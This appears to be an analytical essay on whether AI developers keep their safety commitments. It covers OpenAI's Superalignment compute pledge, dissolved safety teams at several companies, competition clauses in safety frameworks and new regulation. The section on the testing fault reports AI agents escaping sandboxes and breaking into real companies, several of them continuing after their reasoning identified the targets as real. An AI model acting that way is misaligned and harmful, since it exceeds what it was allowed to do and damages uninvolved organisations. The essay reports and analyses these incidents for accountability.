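On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The name comes from "alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

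OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of its compute pledge. At the top, directly after introducing the new team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the 20% is spread over four years and goes to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with many teams expected to contribute.

Because the pledge covered only computing power "secured to date", it was much smaller than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by July 2023, it had pledged 200 units, or 50 a year over four years. If it used 500 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those 50 units would fall from 10% of its computing in the first year to about 1% in the fourth.

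OpenAI apparently didn't give its safety team the computing power it had promised. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

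One of the six said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

The team did publish one substantial paper, in December 2023, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. By then Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman and had stopped working at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the public pledge needed a powerful executive to press for it and had little effect on budget decisions without one.

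Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team, and it merged their work into its broader research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing and less on theories about how to make future models safe. That may be a sensible research strategy, but OpenAI had made the 2023 pledge specifically for future models.

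John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) lists him with seven other researchers who had left by then, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. All three had worked on the December paper, so OpenAI lost much of the team's expertise even though it kept the research topic.

The people best placed to say that OpenAI hadn't met its pledge had a reason to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

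### What became of the 20%

In July 2024 five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it would not, what percentage it was allocating instead (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but it gave no current figure. It also told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, and Altman wrote on X that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV).

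The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But those contributions were to be towards aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it could meet the pledge without doing anything new.

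OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much of it has gone to safety. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be keeping it, and the announcement was still on its website in September 2026. Outsiders can't prove a breach, but OpenAI came close to abandoning the pledge when it under-resourced the team it had presented as its main bet, closed that team within a year and then described the pledge in broader terms.

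### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised on whether OpenAI and society were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Brundage wrote that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. He said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the others around the company. Brundage was also arranging to pass some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment.

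OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganization and said the staff were doing similar work in other roles. Achiam had left the company by August.

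Neither team was responsible for a promise as specific as the 20%. OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Closing such a small support unit is weak evidence of a retreat on safety. AGI Readiness was a greater loss because its job included telling OpenAI's leaders things they might not want to hear. Any AGI Readiness projects that moved to Mission Alignment had lost their team twice by early 2026.

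### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The most important case of 2026 is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was behind the company's frontier safety framework. OpenAI set up the team in October 2023 to study the catastrophic risks of its most advanced models. These included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion and self-replicating models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026).

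In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that models were training much faster and release cycles had shortened. As a result, he wrote, OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

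The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that this is much the same arrangement the newspaper described. OpenAI and the newspaper mostly disagree about whether to call it disbanding. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, now works only on AI systems that improve themselves.

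OpenAI's framework stayed in force after the team was dissolved, and its first test since then went fairly well. The company slowed work on Astra in August, so the commitment could still restrain it without a separate team. One reason may be that, under the framework, test results are reviewed and safeguards recommended by a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which wasn't abolished along with the team.

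OpenAI did worse on its promise, quoted in Fortune (2026), to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards. Specifying them would naturally have been the Preparedness team's job. But OpenAI hadn't done so while the team was intact either, so the reorganization probably isn't the main reason the safeguards were still unspecified when OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

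OpenAI called the change streamlining. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the main business before a stock market listing, and he applied this to more than safety. OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video app, and in November split its robotics team between research and product groups (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*). Many of the year's departures had nothing to do with safety either. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer alongside the heads of safety and ethics, and quotes a source who considered the exits an overdue removal of weak leaders.

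TNW gives the best argument for spreading the work out. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its assessors may sit far from the engineers who understand the model. Specialists in biology and hacking have little in common, so dividing them by subject makes sense. But some risks cross those boundaries. The Hugging Face attack involved both hacking and coordination between agents, and a specialist looking only at hacking could miss the coordination. The reporting line is another weakness. Jain reports to Glaese, so an objection to a release first reaches someone who is responsible for delivering research as well as for safety.

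### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Microsoft broke up such a team before OpenAI did. Its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles to features, had about thirty people in 2020. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, as Platformer reported at the time. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders badly wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

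Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had added staff there and in product teams. The principles therefore survived, but former members of the dissolved team said that colleagues often hadn't known how to apply them to a product, and that teaching colleagues to do so had been the team's job. Microsoft dissolved the team four months before it signed the White House commitments.

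In 2022, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which examined the possible harms of new products. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, which had checked AI systems for problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Meta had signed the White House commitments that July but hadn't yet published a frontier safety framework, so the team wasn't responsible for one.

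In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division and, separately, more than a hundred in the organisation that checked products against its privacy obligations. Meta said that automated checks could now handle much of the routine work. Those checks may well be adequate for small changes, but they are less likely than human reviewers to spot a danger that nobody has written a rule for.

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI Principles. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. In January 2024, after the team's leader had left, Google moved most of its members to Trust and Safety, the division that handles abuse of Google's products. A year later Google dropped its pledge on weapons. There is no evidence that the move caused this, since Google's leaders made and explained the decision openly. But by then the people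 who had applied the principles no longer formed a separate team.

### Departures at xAI and Anthropic

xAI's safety staff shrank without the company announcing that it had dissolved a team. Several safety leads left in the weeks before the January 2026 scandal over Grok's sexualised images, and former employees later said the company barely had a safety organisation left. Elon Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and didn't belong in a separate department without power. He is right that a powerless team achieves little, but if safety is everyone's job, nobody in particular has to explain lapses such as xAI's late safety framework.

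Anthropic has lost prominent safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 and wrote publicly that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no public sign that it closed his team or any other major safety team. It has also gained Leike and Schulman, who both left OpenAI to join it.

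### Are dissolutions rarer under some structures?

The table covers teams that a company closed or split up, and leaves out individual departures.

| Company and date | Team | Commitment it worked on | Structure at the time | Successor | Did the commitment survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Ethics and Society | AI principles in product design | Listed corporation, no controlling holder | Office of Responsible AI and product teams | Principles survived; the team's own work largely ended |
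| Meta, November 2023 | Responsible AI | Checks on the fairness and safety of AI systems | Listed corporation, founder-controlled | Generative AI and infrastructure groups | Work moved; outsiders can't check how much continued |
| Google, January 2024 | Responsible Innovation | Reviews against the AI Principles | Listed corporation, founder-controlled | Mostly Trust and Safety | Reviews moved; Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
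| OpenAI, May 2024 | Superalignment | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Broader research groups | In broader words only; no public accounts |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | AGI Readiness | No specific public promise | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and others | Work moved; nothing specific to check |
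| OpenAI, early 2026 | Mission Alignment | No specific public promise | PBC under a nonprofit | Other teams, and a chief futurist who soon left | Work moved, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (disputed) | Preparedness | Tests under the Preparedness Framework | PBC under a nonprofit | Separate leaders under the head of safety | Work moved; the framework stayed in force |

Four of the seven cases happened at OpenAI, two under its old structure and two under its new one. Nonprofit control therefore didn't prevent dissolutions, and no public record shows the nonprofit's board objecting to one. It is unclear whether breaking up the Preparedness team needed the Safety and Security Committee's approval, because the contract setting out the committee's powers hasn't been published.

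Anthropic has no case in the table, which fits the idea that its trust protects safety work. But Anthropic is younger than the others, markets itself on safety and hasn't been through mass layoffs, so it may have had less reason to cut safety work.

Counting dissolutions also penalises companies that set up separate teams and announce them. OpenAI tends to name its safety teams and launch them publicly, so journalists notice when they disappear. xAI never formally established a safety team, so it has no dissolution to count.

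The circumstances of these changes look more alike than the companies' structures do. Microsoft and Meta made their cuts while reducing costs across the company, and the Preparedness change came during preparations for a listing. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed when their leaders resigned, and Google's team lost its leader shortly before the company split it. A safety team seems most at risk when its leader leaves or when management wants a leaner company, and either can happen under any form of ownership.

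### What can outlast a team

A named officer gives outsiders someone to ask, but the post lasts only as long as whoever can abolish it chooses to keep it. Anthropic's framework created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024 with its duties intact, but Anthropic still weakened the policy itself in 2026. OpenAI also had a head of preparedness, but Scandinaro held the job for only about five months before management gave him a narrower one.

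A reporting line to the board is more secure if managers can't close it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee survived every reorganization of the staff below it, and since October 2025 its authority has rested on an agreement with California's attorney general. But the committee still relies on staff to tell it what is happening, and a reorganization can remove them.

Facebook, now Meta, accepted privacy rules in a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The resulting order requires compliance officers whom only an independent board committee can remove, so even Mark Zuckerberg can't dismiss them. It also requires regular outside assessments for twenty years. These duties bind the company regardless of who does the work, so they remained when Meta cut its reviewers in 2025. The order doesn't guarantee compliance, and in 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully,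 which Meta disputed. But the commission could make that accusation without having to prove that Meta had meant to keep a promise.

According to Fortune, the EU's AI Act has since August 2025 required frontier labs to adopt a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the act commits companies that sign its safety chapter to assign responsibility for severe risks and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. OpenAI signed the code, so regulators can reasonably ask who now does the Preparedness team's work and with what resources.

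The senators asked almost the same question about the 20% in 2024, and OpenAI could answer it without giving a figure. Avoiding a figure would have been harder if the pledge had fixed an amount of computing power for each quarter and required a named person to report its use to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee would have seen a shortfall within months, whether or not the Superalignment team still existed.

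## Do competition, leadership or regulation explain the records better than structure does?

Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all broken up safety teams, although they are controlled differently. Ordinary shareholders elect Microsoft's board, founders control Meta's and Google's, and a foundation controls OpenAI's. Competition could explain the breakups better than ownership does, because all four companies face it. So could the character of the people in charge, who in several cases chose the legal form themselves. Regulation is the newest influence, since binding rules on frontier developers date only from 2025.

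### The case for competition

Lévesque makes the fullest case for competition as the explanation in her report for the AI Now Institute. She argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their legal differences, are all "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". AI costs so much to build and run that developers must keep raising money, and she doubts that this gives them the right incentives to put a public mission first. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque 2026), which announced the report, adds that stock market listings intensify the pressure but also give activists new tools.

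Anthropic's finances fit this argument only partly. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But Mowshowitz calculates that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing, so no investor could have left it short of money that autumn. It had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, roughly six times its cash, and to pay for that it must keep selling and therefore keep up with its rivals.

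Google is harder for Lévesque to explain because it dropped its weapons pledge and weakened its promise to pause without needing outside investors. Competition for customers and researchers seems to affect even a rich company. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they weakened shareholders, because other groups around them may threaten their missions more than shareholders do. Employees and a business partner, not a shareholder vote, reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

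The weak point in Lévesque's claim is the word "any". When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, it said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI may have been protecting its value before a listing, with an angry public and an attorney general watching. But if every sacrifice counts as self-interest, no evidence could refute the claim. Sacrifices that outsiders could not see are better tests, such as the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested, which became public only through a trial.

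Competition for staff can also push companies towards keeping their promises. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that outside criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

Some of those staff blame the race itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* uses his account to illustrate how each developer can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is not. According to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, employees of frontier developers organised a letter in July that drew more than 1,300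 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international slowdown before competition made one impossible.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety frameworks take competition into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

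Suppose OpenAI requires five safeguards for a model that could help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases a similar model with two. OpenAI could drop to three. Another developer with a similar clause could then point to both companies and reduce its own safeguards. The least careful developer would have lowered the standard for everyone without any company breaking a promise.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then press the US government to regulate. The 2026 version goes further by making a pause depend on Anthropic's lead. Meta's promise to stop development can also lapse if a competitor's model is equally dangerous. Google DeepMind says, more softly, that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar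 ones. A company under a nonprofit, one with a purpose trust and two founder-controlled corporations have all tied their promises to what others do, as competition would predict and structure would not.

The clauses may be well-intentioned, since one developer's restraint prevents little harm if an attacker can already get the same help from another model. OpenAI's clause also requires the company to announce that it is weakening its safeguards, which is better for outsiders than doing so quietly. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. If it did, structure might matter, because OpenAI's committee could refuse to approve the weaker safeguards, whereas at Meta the managers who wanted the release would also judge whether the rival's model was equivalent.

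Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei's pledge to "pace" training, made on the first day of trading, therefore looks more conditional than it sounded.

### The same testing fault at three companies

Three companies' responses to the same accident offer an unusually good comparison. Anthropic, Meta and Google used Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that runs security tests for AI developers. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data, and it is meant to have no access to the real internet. A configuration error gave the models internet access, and models from all three developers broke into real organisations.

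Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning identified the system as real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

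According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company and changed its internal systems. In May, Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and used login details it had found online to enter two others. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped itself each time.

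The table adds OpenAI, whose agents found their own way out of its sandboxes before they attacked Hugging Face.

| Company | Control | First public account by the company | Pause it announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | 21 July, five days after the victim's | Some training, for two weeks |
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | 30 July, a week after it began its review | All cyber tests at first; riskier training for several weeks |
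| Meta | One founder | 5 August, after a press report | None |
| Google | Two founders | 18 September, after a press report | None |

Ownership can hardly explain why an error by Irregular, a contractor they shared, affected Anthropic, Meta and Google, but the companies responded differently. Irregular said it told the affected developers in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July. Counting from 27 July, Anthropic took three days to inform the public, Meta took nine and Google took 53.

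Google told the three companies and the authorities, but saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That defence is weaker because Anthropic published a similar case, in which its unreleased model also stopped by itself. Meta's public statement was brief and vague, according to *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026).

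The two companies with public-interest structures come first in the table and were the only ones to announce a pause. With four companies, chance alone would put those two on top one time in six. OpenAI's place is also generous, because it kept quiet about an incident much as Google did about its own. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a small German-language wiki and other sites. Researchers found about 18,000 posts by the agents on the wiki. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the takeover until the report appeared, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

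Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly, but its first account was too favorable to the company. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' alignment. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reach its target and tried eight times to quit the test, but a software fault kept it running. It then broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that by then Anthropic blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in its models. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

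Competition may have encouraged Anthropic's openness. The company began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and its July post lists four ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. A company that sells itself on safety benefits from that contrast. The need to be honest with investors doesn't explain the difference between the companies, since Google and Meta already had public shareholders and Anthropic didn't.

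The pauses are harder to explain by competition alone. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, but didn't reveal this until 31 August. By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training, apparently without knowing that its closest rival had slowed down too. But both pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and customer products, and most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop. Meta and Google could also argue that they had less to pause, because Irregular had fixed the fault.

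### Leaders who choose the structure

PYMNTS's *Humanity-First Corporate Structures Highlight AI’s Growing Mind-Body Problem* notes that Anthropic's founders ran OpenAI's safety and policy work before setting up a public benefit corporation. If concern about safety led them both to choose that form and to spend money on safeguards, the form would be correlated with good conduct without causing it. Replacing a company's leader should then change its conduct a lot even if its form stays the same, and changing only its form should have little effect.

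OpenAI changed its form in October 2025 while Altman remained chief executive. Its record then improved on releases and got worse on containment. An article from The Fletcher School treats the removal of the word "safety" from OpenAI's mission statement, and the end of its mission alignment team, as signs that profit had become the higher priority, but OpenAI removed the word before the restructuring. xAI also kept the same leader when it dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, and it published at least as much about safety as before.

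Neither change in corporate structure clearly changed the company's conduct. The leadership and competition explanations both predict this, so these cases are evidence against the structural explanation, but they don't show which of the other two is right.

A change of leader under the same corporate structure would better separate the effects of leadership and structure, but there are few good examples. OpenAI had other chief executives for only five days in 2023. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily control from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, and the lab stayed a division of Alphabet. The Gemini break-ins happened under Hassabis and became public under Kavukcuoglu, so they don't help with the comparison, but the next few safety reports might. The clearest test will come when Anthropic's founders leave. The trust and the public benefit purpose would remain, and if the company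 still held back profitable models, it would be hard to give the founders all the credit.

Stated concern about safety is by itself a poor predictor of whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Fan and Nguyen find that worries about AI safety motivated the structures of both Anthropic and xAI. Musk and the Amodeis therefore began with similar stated motives and similar legal forms, yet Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and xAI came seventh. Musk's concern could have been less sincere, but that explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is how xAI later behaved.

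It is difficult to measure leadership separately from conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tries to, and gives Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body besides its board and 50% for a strong "tone from the top". The raters wanted more evidence that its leaders emphasised safety day to day. Because they worked from the company's published policies, the 50% score reflects what Anthropic wrote about its leaders more than how they behave.

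Structure may also influence who leads. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* attributes the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI to that company's 2019 change into a capped-profit company. This account is probably too simple, because the founders stayed for more than a year after the change and Dario Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such drove them out. Still, if a company's structure affects who joins and who leaves, it can shape conduct through them, so leadership and structure aren't entirely competing explanations.

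Companies with good leaders can still revise their promises. Anthropic's founders were still running the company, under a structure they had designed, when they dropped their pledge to pause. Leadership explains Anthropic's costly individual decisions better than it explains that change, which Anthropic itself attributed to competition.

### Laws that apply to every structure

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley called for government regulation in 2024, after leaving OpenAI's board. California and the European Union have since made some safety promises legally binding.

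California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest frontier developers whatever their legal form. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Because the law punishes breaches but allows revisions, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, which suggests they took such advice.

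Under the law, a critical incident mostly has to involve death, injury, a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Gemini's break-ins in May probably met none of these conditions, so Google could keep them quiet without breaking the law. Each company used its own judgement about disclosure.

The European rules allow much larger fines than the Californian law, which caps them at $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which would be about $6 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer yet.

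The EU also offers a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Founders controlled Google, Meta and xAI at the time, but each company chose differently, so ownership is a poor predictor here too.

These laws came too late to explain most of the record. The companies already differed in the White House scores, which used evidence up to December 2024, before SB 53 existed and before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Regulation better explains why developers' published documents have become more alike since then.

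The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either law. Executives signed it for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Structure matters more as a result, because the boards differ in their independence. At Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust could insist on a demanding auditor, while Meta's directors owe their seats to the chief executive of the company being audited.

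The companies also try to shape the rules. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had given $25 million with his wife to a political group that opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI said the donation was personal. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to a group that wants states to keep their power to regulate AI.

Wiblin reports that Anthropic also privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluations or report incidents. The bill would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. Under the bill, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic doesn't trust the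 Trump administration with broader powers, but argues that the company could have left those powers with the states.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trust or safety-minded founders will reliably favour outside enforcement. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. According to Wiblin, the planned changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.
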